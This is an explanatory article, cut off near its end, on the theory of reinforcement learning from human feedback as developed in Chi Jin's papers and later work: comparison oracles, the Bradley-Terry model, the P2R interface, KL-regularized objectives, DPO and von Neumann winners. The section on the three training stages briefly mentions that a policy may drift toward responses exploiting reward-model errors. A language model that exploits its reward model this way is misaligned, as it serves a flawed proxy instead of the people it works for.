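# Chi Jin on the theory of RLHF and preference learning for language models

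## Chi Jin's work and the basics of learning from preferences

Chi Jin is a machine learning researcher at Princeton University who works mainly on the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act well by trial and error. Since 2023 he has also published, always with co-authors, on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the program learns from people's judgments that one outcome is better than another instead of from a score. Developers use RLHF to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Jin's papers examine what this training requires, the assumptions about people it relies on, and how to extend it beyond a single reply.

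### Career and record on preferences

Jin studied physics at Peking University and received his doctorate in computer science from Berkeley in 2019, under Michael I. Jordan. He became known for proofs about algorithms that practitioners already used. He gave the first proof that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, efficiently escapes saddle points, where the slope is zero but the function is not at a minimum. He also gave the first proof that Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, is efficient in problems where the program must explore. In October 2025 Jin announced on X that Princeton had promoted him to associate professor with tenure. On 28 January 2026 he announced there that he was on sabbatical and had started at OpenAI, "working on building AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Neither post mentions RLHF or alignment.

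His work on preferences consists of four papers and some talks. In the central paper, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved that existing reward-based algorithms can be reused for many models of human preference with little or no loss of efficiency. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot hands on human choices between videos. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), a group of thirteen authors mostly from Google, adapted preference training to language models that solve mathematics problems using a code interpreter. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the usual model of preferences on records of games and on votes between chatbots.

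Jin's talks closely follow the theory paper. He gave *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* as an invited talk at a workshop on preference-based learning at ICML 2023, a leading machine learning conference. He gave a talk under the same title at a 2024 symposium on AI and mathematics, with an abstract that matches the paper's nearly word for word. The posts at the top of his X profile are about theorem proving, games, his Princeton course and his students' new jobs. Princeton University's *Chi Jin* profile, which derives its topics from his publications, lists reinforcement learning first and sample complexity second. The record is mostly technical, consisting of theorems and experiments that are nearly all joint work, and it includes no extended statement of his views on RLHF as a way of making AI systems safe.

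### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that makes the choices) acts in an environment. Each action moves the environment from its current state to a new one, possibly at random. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, theorists call the setup a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a probability distribution over the available actions. One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function assigns a number to what happens along the way, and the value of a policy is the average total reward it collects. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation that Jin supervised, Ding (2026) explains that the designer encodes the desired outcome as a number and leaves the behaviour open, and that a simple reward can still lead to an intricate strategy.

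A language model that answers only once is easy to describe in the terms of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), treats the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action, so the trajectory is one step long. This no longer fits when the model writes some code, reads the interpreter's output and continues. Xiong and colleagues therefore start with the prompt as the state and add each piece of reasoning, code and interpreter output to it until the model gives its final answer.

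All of this presupposes that somebody can write the reward down. In Go, the reward can simply be the result of the game. Writing one was harder for the robot hands that Ding and colleagues trained. A manually designed reward for completing the task (catching an object, opening a bottle cap) was often enough to get the task done, but the fingers might twist around each other after a throw, or grip in a way that no person would. It is difficult to write a formula for "moves like a human hand", but labelers needed only a brief introduction to pick the more human-like of two videos. Five labelers watched pairs of videos side by side and answered left, right or not sure. The researchers fitted a reward function to the answers, added its score to the original task reward, trained the policies further, and repeated the process. After four rounds, they measured a 22.3% improvement in the probability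 that people preferred the new behaviour to that of the original policies. The human judgments here supplement an existing task reward, whereas in the problem that Wang and colleagues analyse, comparisons are the only source of information about the reward.

### From a choice to a number

Inferring rewards from choices requires an assumption about how people choose. Wang and colleagues model the human evaluator as a "comparison oracle". Every trajectory has a true reward r. Given trajectories A and B, the oracle uses a fixed function (the link function) to turn the difference r(A) − r(B) into a probability, and picks A with that probability. The learning algorithm receives only the oracle's choice. Wang and colleagues also require both trajectories to come from actual runs, because people may find it hard to judge something artificial, such as random pixels.

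The most common link function is the logistic curve, and with it the assumption becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that a person picks A. In 100 comparisons, people should pick A about 73 times. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and about 0.88 when A's reward is higher by 2.

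Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because the formula contains only the difference between them. Liu and colleagues state that pairwise comparisons can only identify differences in reward, not absolute levels. Even unlimited comparisons between A and B would not show whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

The model also ties separate comparisons together. If an answer C has a reward of 0, people prefer B to C 73% of the time, and the model requires that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. A hundred answers therefore need only a hundred scores instead of 4,950 separate win probabilities. But this is a strong assumption about people. For instance, it rules out a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tang and colleagues set out to test whether real data fit the model.

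### How RLHF trains a language model

The standard procedure has three stages and starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses written by people. These responses are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single right response to imitate. It is often much easier to say which of two drafts is better than to write a good one.

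The next stage collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them. Developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a component that produces one number, the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. They then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gives to the person's choice. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, but if it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the penalty is about 1.31 and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

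In the last stage the language model itself becomes the policy, and reinforcement learning raises its average score. Developers do not simply maximize the score, though. The reward model is only an estimate, and a policy under enough pressure may drift towards responses that exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, one samples responses from π and averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under π to their probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets the strength of the KL regularization. The best policy for the objective multiplies the reference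 probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. A smaller β therefore makes the policy more sensitive to differences in score. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their scores differ by 1, the better one becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute that best policy directly for a large language model, because the rescaling runs over every possible response. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, approximates it step by step. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and makes those that did better than expected more likely. To keep a single update from going too far, PPO clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1, so that pushing further in the rewarded direction brings no gain. The clip limits the distance from the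 previous policy, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from π_ref. Ding and colleagues used PPO for their robot hands, where the existing task reward helped keep the behaviour sensible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. If the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, then the reward of a response must equal β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. This gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone, so developers can fit the policy to a fixed set of comparisons much as they would otherwise fit the reward model, without sampling new responses.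 As Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still assumes that a single scalar reward underlies people's choices and that the Bradley-Terry model links that reward to the choices.

### Two costs and a question

An algorithm that learns from comparisons needs both runs in the environment and people's time, and Wang and colleagues count these separately. Sample complexity is the number of runs the algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within some small ε of the best possible. Query complexity is the number of times it has to query a human evaluator.

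In the robot hand experiments, simulated runs far outnumbered human comparisons. In the first round, Ding and colleagues trained ten policies on each of 20 tasks for 20,000 episodes each, or four million simulated runs. They collected 1,000 human comparisons per round, at 10 to 20 seconds each, so the labeling took a few hours. Collecting a comparison for each of the four million runs would have taken more than 11,000 hours, even at the faster pace. They also cut each pair of trajectories into overlapping windows of about a third of a second, which turned 1,000 comparisons into 100,000 to 200,000 training examples, though all the windows from one pair share the same human judgment. The imbalance is similar for a chatbot, since a computer can produce responses far faster than anyone can read them.

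Comparisons might be expected to be a poor substitute for rewards. Anyone who knows r(A) and r(B) can simulate a comparison by flipping a suitably weighted coin, but a single comparison doesn't reveal the rewards because it shows only which answer won. In the earlier example, where the true difference was 1, even 100 independent comparisons of the same two answers would typically narrow the difference only to between 0.6 and 1.5. The difference is harder to estimate when one answer is much better. Differences of 5 and 6, for example, correspond to win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, which take a very large number of comparisons to tell apart. An algorithm that could observe the reward would learn it from a single run, or from a handful if the observation were noisy. Wang, Liu and Jin asked whether this loss of information means that learning a good policy takes more data, and if so, whether it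 takes more runs or more human comparisons.

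## What it costs to learn from comparisons instead of rewards

Wang and colleagues proved that learning from comparisons needs no more runs in the environment than learning from rewards. All the extra work falls to the people making the comparisons, and there can be a great deal of it. The proof places the Preference-to-Reward Interface (P2R) between an existing algorithm and the human evaluators. Whenever the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, P2R uses the evaluators' comparisons to supply a number close enough to the true one.

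### The Preference-to-Reward Interface

P2R starts with a set of candidate reward functions, and the proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is one of them. P2R also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed point of comparison. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory τ, P2R goes through these steps:

1. It computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every candidate r still in the set.
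2. If all the candidates agree to within a tolerance, it returns the value from any one of them, and nobody has to compare anything.
3. If they disagree, people compare τ with τ₀ many times. P2R takes the share of comparisons that τ won and runs the link function backwards to get a reward difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 73% becomes a difference of 1.
4. It then drops every candidate whose predictions are too far from the labels collected so far, judged by the sum of squared errors.

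Suppose two candidate reward functions remain and the tolerance is 0.1. If their values for a trajectory are 1.00 and 1.02 above τ₀, P2R returns a label immediately. If their values for another trajectory are 0.2 and 1.0 above τ₀, people have to compare it with τ₀, and a win rate of 73% eliminates the first candidate. Every label is off by the same amount, r(τ₀), so the best policy stays the same.

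Two other ways to get rewards from comparisons are more obvious than P2R. One is to have people judge every trajectory the algorithm produces, but then their workload grows with the length of training, and training stops at each step to wait for them. The other is to fit a complete reward model first, as chatbot developers do. That works if good data already exist. Otherwise somebody has to find the trajectories that matter, which Wang and colleagues point out is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning. With P2R, the algorithm explores, and people judge only some of the trajectories it finds.

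### Why P2R eventually stops asking

The number of trajectories that people must judge depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … in which every new input can still come as a surprise. Formally, for some ε′ no smaller than a chosen precision, each xᵢ must have two functions f and g in the class with

√( Σ_{j<i} (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))² ) ≤ ε′  and  |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ ε′.

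The two functions nearly match on all the earlier inputs but differ on the new one. If the reward is a table with unrelated entries, knowing some entries doesn't help predict the others, so the eluder dimension is about the number of entries. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm asks people about a trajectory only when two surviving candidates clearly disagree about it. At least one of the two must then be wrong, even though it fitted all the earlier labels. The trajectories that people judge therefore form the kind of sequence used to define the eluder dimension d, so there can be at most d of them.

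P2R's labels are slightly wrong, so the algorithm that uses them has to tolerate the errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy in the same number of runs when each run's reward is off by up to g. For problems with small tables of states and actions, g is about ε/H, where H is the number of steps in a run, because errors in single steps can add up over the run.

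The main result, Theorem 4, combines these two quantities. Suppose a g-robust algorithm needs C runs to find an ε-optimal policy from rewards. With P2R it finds one, with high probability, in the same C runs and about

d² / (α²g²)

comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. The theorem requires a known link function with a positive slope everywhere in that range.

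One factor of d is the number of trajectories to judge, and the rest is the number of comparisons for each trajectory. The errors of up to d labels add up in the test that eliminates candidates, so each label must be accurate to about g/√d. An error in the win rate can cause a reward error 1/α times as large, so the win rate must be accurate to about αg/√d. Averaging n independent comparisons gives an accuracy of about 1/√n, so each trajectory needs about d/(α²g²) comparisons.

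The formula does not include C, the number of runs, but this depends on the algorithm already being somewhat robust to errors. Wang and colleagues also show how to make any algorithm robust, but only to errors of about 1/C. Setting g = 1/C in the formula gives d²C²/α² comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of runs.

### A small example in numbers

For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with a standard algorithm and get a bound of H³SA/ε² episodes (complete runs) and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Here people compare single steps (one action in one state), with rewards between 0 and 1. Two rewards then differ by at most 1, and the smallest slope of the logistic curve over that range is 0.197.

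For a problem with 5 steps, 10 states, 5 actions and an allowed error of 0.5, the bound is 25,000 episodes and about 6.5 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is about 130,000 comparisons for each of the 50 state-action pairs. At ten seconds per comparison, all 6.5 million would take about 18,000 hours.

An algorithm that needed ten times as many episodes but tolerated the same reward error would still need 6.5 million comparisons, which is 260 times the original number of episodes. This number is an upper bound that guarantees success, and a real run might need far fewer.

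The cost rises steeply when rewards can differ by more than 1, because the logistic curve flattens. The last column shows the comparisons in the same example if only the slope changes:

| Largest reward difference | Win rate of the better option | Slope α | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 6.5 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 5.7 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 120 trillion |

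When people compare whole trajectories, the total rewards can easily differ by a large amount. If each step can earn up to 1, two trajectories of H steps can differ by as much as H, and the slope at that difference shrinks exponentially with H. Wang and colleagues left this as an open problem and conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace the smallest slope over the whole range.

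### Fewer comparisons, and whether they are independent

Some of the extra difficulty of learning from comparisons comes from treating the reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box that accepts only accurate numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore also modified one algorithm directly, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), which keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and acts on the most favourable one. The preference-based version, P-OMLE, keeps plausible reward functions as well. In each round it picks the policy and model with the largest predicted gain over τ₀, runs the policy, and gets one comparison between the new trajectory and τ₀. It then keeps the reward functions under which the recorded choices are nearly as probable as under the best-fitting one.

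P-OMLE never has to turn one pair's win rate into a precise reward, so it can combine evidence from many trajectories. The number of comparisons it needs grows linearly with the eluder dimension, rather than with its cube as when OMLE runs on top of P2R. However, the number now also depends on how hard the environment is to learn, and it still includes the factor 1/α².

Another way to save effort is to have people rank K trajectories at once. Wang and colleagues assume the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry in which a person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining item, with probabilities that depend on the rewards. Under this model, pairs within one ranking that share no items count as independent comparisons. A list with K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ would thus yield K/2 independent comparisons per query and reduce the number of queries by a factor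 of about K.

Wang and colleagues write that it "seems improbable" that one evaluator would rank the copies independently, and that the saving may be an artifact of the model. They raise this doubt only for rankings, but it also applies to P2R's repeated queries. The proof averages the answers for each pair and applies a bound that requires them to be independent. A person who has just preferred τ to τ₀ will probably prefer it again, in which case the hundredth answer adds almost no information. If the person always answers the same way, the win rate is 100% and P2R assigns the largest reward difference allowed, even if the preference is slight.

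Asking a different person each time makes independence more plausible, but it changes what the reward means. A 73% win rate then measures how many people prefer τ rather than how strongly anyone prefers it. The small example would also need about 130,000 people for each pair. P-OMLE is less exposed to this problem because it does not require repeating a pair.

### Later work on the exponential cost

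In theory written specifically for language models, the number of comparisons needed also grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the reward. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, asked whether any sample-efficient algorithm could avoid this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, answered yes for models that give a single reply. They argue that the problem matters in practice because one response is often almost certain to be preferred over another, for instance when a question has a unique correct answer.

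They attribute this to algorithms comparing new responses with an opponent that is too weak. Suppose two responses have rewards of 9 and 10, and each faces an opponent with a reward of 0. The weaker response loses about once in 8,100 comparisons and the stronger about once in 22,000, so it takes a huge number of comparisons to tell them apart. Against an opponent with a reward of 9, they would win 50% and 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough. P2R is vulnerable to this problem because it always uses the same opponent, τ₀, which comes from a random policy.

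Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. In each interval it trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent, with a bonus for policies that might win often, and the trained policy becomes the next opponent. As long as the opponent is far below the best policy, the new policy beats it clearly more than half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means the new policy's reward is higher by at least a fixed amount. After about R_max intervals, the opponent is good enough that the relevant comparisons fall on the steep part of the Bradley-Terry curve.

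The resulting bound is about d·R_max⁷/ε² samples, which is polynomial in R_max, but the seventh power is large. With a range of 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, more than the factor 1/α² in the older bound, which is about 23,000. With a range of 10, R_max⁷ is 10 million and 1/α² is about 485 million, and the new bound's advantage grows quickly at larger ranges. This compares only how the two bounds depend on the range, since their other factors differ. The main theorem also assumes realizability and win probabilities that are linear in d known features.

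Chen and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, using a reward model in place of human judges. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, slightly more than the 73.0% for the method of Xie and colleagues and the 72.4% for repeated DPO. A more informative test compared training on two responses from the current model with training on one response from the current model and one from the initial model. After two rounds, both versions beat the initial model about 87% of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 for the first and −4.09 for the second. Training against the weaker initial model taught the second version to beat that model but improved its responses less overall.

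The conjecture about local slopes also has support. According to *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers had already removed the dependence on the slope from the regret (the total shortfall from the best choice) in linear logistic bandits, a simpler one-step problem. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) replaced a global slope constant with one measured around the true parameters, for link functions that satisfy a smoothness condition. They note that the global constant may be far too pessimistic in many practical cases. Neither result covers the long trajectories that Wang and colleagues had in mind.

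### Greedy sampling under KL regularization

Wang and colleagues analyse reward maximization without the KL penalty that developers use in practice. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) showed that with the penalty, for single replies and a small enough error ε, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². They also proved a matching lower bound.

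This is because, under the regularized objective, a reward error of size e adds only about ηe² to the loss, where η = 1/β and β is the strength of the penalty. The error after n comparisons is roughly 1/√n, so the loss is roughly 1/n. But the loss is now measured against the best regularized policy, which by design gives some probability to worse responses.

The penalty also makes exploration easier. Algorithms in this field usually add a bonus for uncertain options, because they might otherwise never retry an option that looks bad early on. Computing that bonus is often impractical for large models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that an algorithm can do without it. In each round, their algorithm fits a reward to all comparisons so far and computes the best regularized policy for that estimate. It then draws one response from this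 policy and one from the reference policy for people to compare. The total regret after T rounds grows only with log T.

This works because the regularized policy can still produce any response that the reference policy might produce. With rewards between 0 and 1, it gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. But the guarantee also contains the factor e^η, which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1 and makes the guarantee weak. Fixing the rewards between 0 and 1 also keeps the slope of the link function above 0.197, so these results do not solve the exponential problem for large reward ranges.

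The bound of Wu and colleagues still contains the eluder dimension, d. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes it. Any two policies in the process differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in the probability of a response, so a reward estimate that fits the past data must also be fairly accurate on the responses the next policy produces. The resulting regret bound is about η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of candidate reward functions. The comparable bound with an exploration bonus is about η·d·log(NT), so greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2η)·log T is smaller than d. Over a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension above roughly 100 for η = 1 and above 6 billion for η = 10. In a simulation with three prompts and three responses, greedy sampling had lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate,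 and using an exploration bonus gave lower regret when the penalty was weak.

Learning looks even faster if only the top-ranked response counts. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proved that the total regret of greedy training then stays below a fixed limit no matter how long training continues. With a fixed set of comparisons, the number needed grows only as log(1/ε). Once the reward model ranks the right response first, its remaining errors don't add to the regret. The proof requires the best response to beat every other available response by a minimum margin, for every candidate reward function. This is demanding for language, where changing one word often produces a response that is practically as good.

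### What carries over to language models

P2R itself cannot be applied to language models because it requires checking whether all the reward functions that fit the data agree about a response, and nobody can check this for every neural network that fits a set of comparisons. Chen and colleagues therefore list the 2023 paper among theoretical works whose methods are impractical for large language models. A developer could train several reward models and consult people when the models disagree, but Theorem 4 would not cover this shortcut.

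The theorem is also most reassuring about the number of runs, which for a chatbot are cheaper than comparisons. Needing no extra runs helps little if training takes millions of comparisons. The more useful lessons are to collect comparisons on which plausible reward models disagree, and comparisons between responses of similar quality. The greedy results also give a reason why ordinary sampling may explore well enough when the KL penalty is strong.

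A developer cannot use any of these bounds to decide how many comparisons to buy. If a neural network can fit arbitrary scores on a million responses, its eluder dimension is at least a million, because the score of each response cannot be inferred from the scores of the others. The d² in Theorem 4 is then at least a trillion, before dividing by α² and g². Removing the eluder dimension does not help much, since the bound still depends on the number of candidate reward functions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 78 billion.

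## When the assumed model of human preferences is wrong

Every bound for P2R depends on how Wang and colleagues model the human evaluator. They assume that a true reward underlies people's choices, that the learner's set of candidate rewards contains it, and that the link function is known and never flat. If one of these assumptions fails, more comparisons may only increase the learner's confidence in a wrong answer.

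### A true reward among the candidates

A reward function ranks all outcomes in a single order, so it cannot represent cycles of preference. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky, who found in 1969 that people's preferences can violate such an order. Cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can fit all three majorities, however large the neural network.

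Realizability can fail even when a true reward exists. Suppose people care about an answer's tone and accuracy, but every candidate reward function depends only on tone. Once a few comparisons have settled how much tone matters, the remaining candidates agree about every new answer, so P2R labels it without anyone checking its accuracy. Alternatively, a comparison may contradict every candidate, leaving P2R with none. The proof of Theorem 4 needs the true reward to stay in the candidate set throughout, and it gives no bound for a set that contains only a close approximation to it.

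### The link function

People reveal only win rates, and the learner needs the link function to turn these into rewards. Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues shows that without it the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. In their example, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always leads to a middle outcome, and a gamble, which leads to a top outcome with probability 0.61 and a bottom outcome with probability 0.39. People prefer top to middle 70% of the time, middle to bottom 80%, and top to bottom 90.3%. The logistic curve fits these win rates, but so does a link made of straight lines, with a slope of 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and about 0.52 beyond it:

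| | Logistic link | Straight-line link |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of top outcome | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Reward of middle outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of bottom outcome | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Average reward of the gamble | −0.024 | +0.005 |
| Best action | Safe action | Gamble |

The probabilities here are corrected. The appendix swaps 0.61 and 0.39 in both the conference paper and the preprint, which makes the safe action better under both links. In this example, choosing wrongly loses only about 1% of the gap between top and bottom.

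Lemma 3 covers a link function that is flat except for a jump at zero, so people always pick the better outcome. Their choices show only how the outcomes rank, not whether an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better or worse than the middle one.

A chatbot that gave its highest-scoring answer would need only the order of the answers, which any increasing link function gets right. But the KL-regularized policy weights each answer by exp(r/β), so the sizes of the differences matter too. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proved that a learner can still find the best policy without knowing the link, if the comparisons are rich enough. If A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, the two differences in reward must be equal under any strictly increasing link. The win rate of A over C is then the win rate for a difference twice as large. With enough answers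 at different levels, chains of such comparisons determine the rewards up to a common scale. The scale doesn't matter in his setting, because he fixes how far the policy may move from the reference.

The three outcomes in Lemma 2 provide no such chain. Kallus still assumes that a true reward exists, that one link function applies to all prompts, and that the policy class contains the best policy. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) applies a similar idea to rating players, fitting the link function along with the scores.

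### The von Neumann winner

Wang and colleagues also analyse general preferences, which they describe only by a table M[τ, τ′] of the probabilities that people prefer trajectory τ to τ′. Without rewards, no policy has the highest value in the usual sense, so they aim for the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. Social choice theorists have studied the same idea since the 1960s, also under the name "maximal lotteries".

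Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 80%. Any single answer loses to one of the others. The von Neumann winner gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Against A, it wins

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5

of the comparisons, and the same calculation against B and C also gives 0.5. B gets the most weight because it has no part in the most lopsided contest, C against A.

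A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives B and C the same score, since each wins 55% of its comparisons overall. Whether a policy that maximizes the score settles on B or C then depends on sampling noise. If it settles on C, people would prefer B 70% of the time. The scores also depend on how the model is fitted. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines them as the closest Bradley-Terry fit to the log-odds of winning, which exists even when the model is wrong. By that definition, C scores about 0.03 higher than B.

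A von Neumann winner always exists, and if two groups of people share one, merging the groups doesn't change it. But if 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other options, the von Neumann winner always gives A, and the other 49% never get their choice. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) therefore go too far when they argue, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that it never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy.

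The von Neumann winner also does not always maximize expected reward when a true reward exists. In the example from Lemma 2, the gamble beats the safe action with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, so it is the von Neumann winner under either link function. But under the logistic link, the safe action has the higher expected reward. This can happen because the von Neumann winner depends on how often a policy wins, while expected reward also depends on the margin. Wang and colleagues therefore equate the two only when actions have deterministic outcomes, a condition that Swamy and colleagues leave out. A chatbot that replies once meets this condition, but an agent whose tools return unpredictable results may not.

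### Finding the winner with two players or one

Wang and colleagues find the von Neumann winner by turning the problem into a game between two players, each controlling an independent copy of the environment. When both have finished, the evaluator compares their trajectories. The player with the preferred trajectory receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each player sees only its own copy, because the final policy will have to act without an opponent. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching to another policy, both players' policies are von Neumann winners.

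When people judge only the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each player can run an existing algorithm for problems in which an adversary may change the rewards in every episode. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, about S²AH³/ε² episodes are enough. In the earlier example with 5 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, about 6.25 million episodes would ensure that no other policy beats the result more than 55% of the time, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The formula has no factor of 1/α² because the algorithm never converts win rates into rewards. However, every episode requires one human comparison, so the human workload grows throughout training, which P2R avoids.

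If preferences depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues use a version of OMLE that still requires a form of realizability, because the learner's set of possible preference tables must contain the true one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes them as the first to consider this learning problem. But Wang and colleagues credit Xiaoyu Chen and others with sample-efficient algorithms for the same goal in 2022, while pointing out that these were computationally inefficient even for small tables.

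Wang and colleagues left open whether standard single-player reinforcement learning could find the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues partly answered this by showing that one learner playing against itself is enough, because the game is symmetric and two identical learners starting from the same policy would keep making the same updates. Their method, SPO, samples several trajectories from the current policy and rewards each one with the share of the others it beats. The average of the policies over training approaches the von Neumann winner.

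But this reward changes whenever the policy changes, whereas standard reinforcement learning has a fixed reward. No fixed reward would work for the cycle above. Maximizing it would lead either to a single answer or to a tie, in which the mixture of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 would earn no more reward than other mixtures.

In simulations with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while training on a learned reward model typically ended up at a single option. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the preference labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse than training on a reward model in some control tasks, probably because fitting a reward model averages out noise.

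Later work applied self-play to language models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) explicitly targets the von Neumann winner, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) approximates it for a game with a KL penalty. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a standard method of this kind can fail when the penalty is weak. In their example, the learner makes no real progress until it has collected roughly e^(1/(4β)) samples, where β is the strength of the penalty. This is about 12 samples for β = 0.1 and 72 billion for β = 0.01. The method samples only from its current policy, so it may never try the responses that would beat that policy. Nan and colleagues avoid the exponential growth in samples by adding a second policy that searches for such responses.

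The versions of these algorithms that developers can run on large models also depart from the theory. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested the practical form of Direct Nash Optimization, an algorithm whose exact form converges to the von Neumann winner. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. But they note that the exact form's guarantees do not apply to the practical form. The practical form relies on an annotator model that gives each response a single rating, and such ratings cannot represent cyclic preferences. GPT-4o was both the annotator and the final judge in this run, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

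### Testing the Bradley-Terry model on games and chatbot votes

Tang and colleagues measured how well real data fit the Bradley-Terry model. They used records of seven games, including chess, tennis and Go, and 1.49 million votes on 129 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated every player's rating from half of each dataset, then checked whether adding these ratings as extra inputs improved a Bradley-Terry model of the other half. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the extra inputs can help only by chance.

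They rejected the model on all eight datasets. The Arena votes passed this first test but failed a second one that was sensitive to cyclic patterns (p = 0.001). With 1.49 million votes, though, even a small deviation can be statistically significant.

They then tested how well different rating systems predict the next result. Elo, usually understood as a running estimate of Bradley-Terry scores, gives each player one number and adjusts it after every game, with larger changes after surprising results. Elo2k gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and the pairwise model tracks a separate win rate for every pair. Predictions are scored with the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model, averaged over all games. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693.

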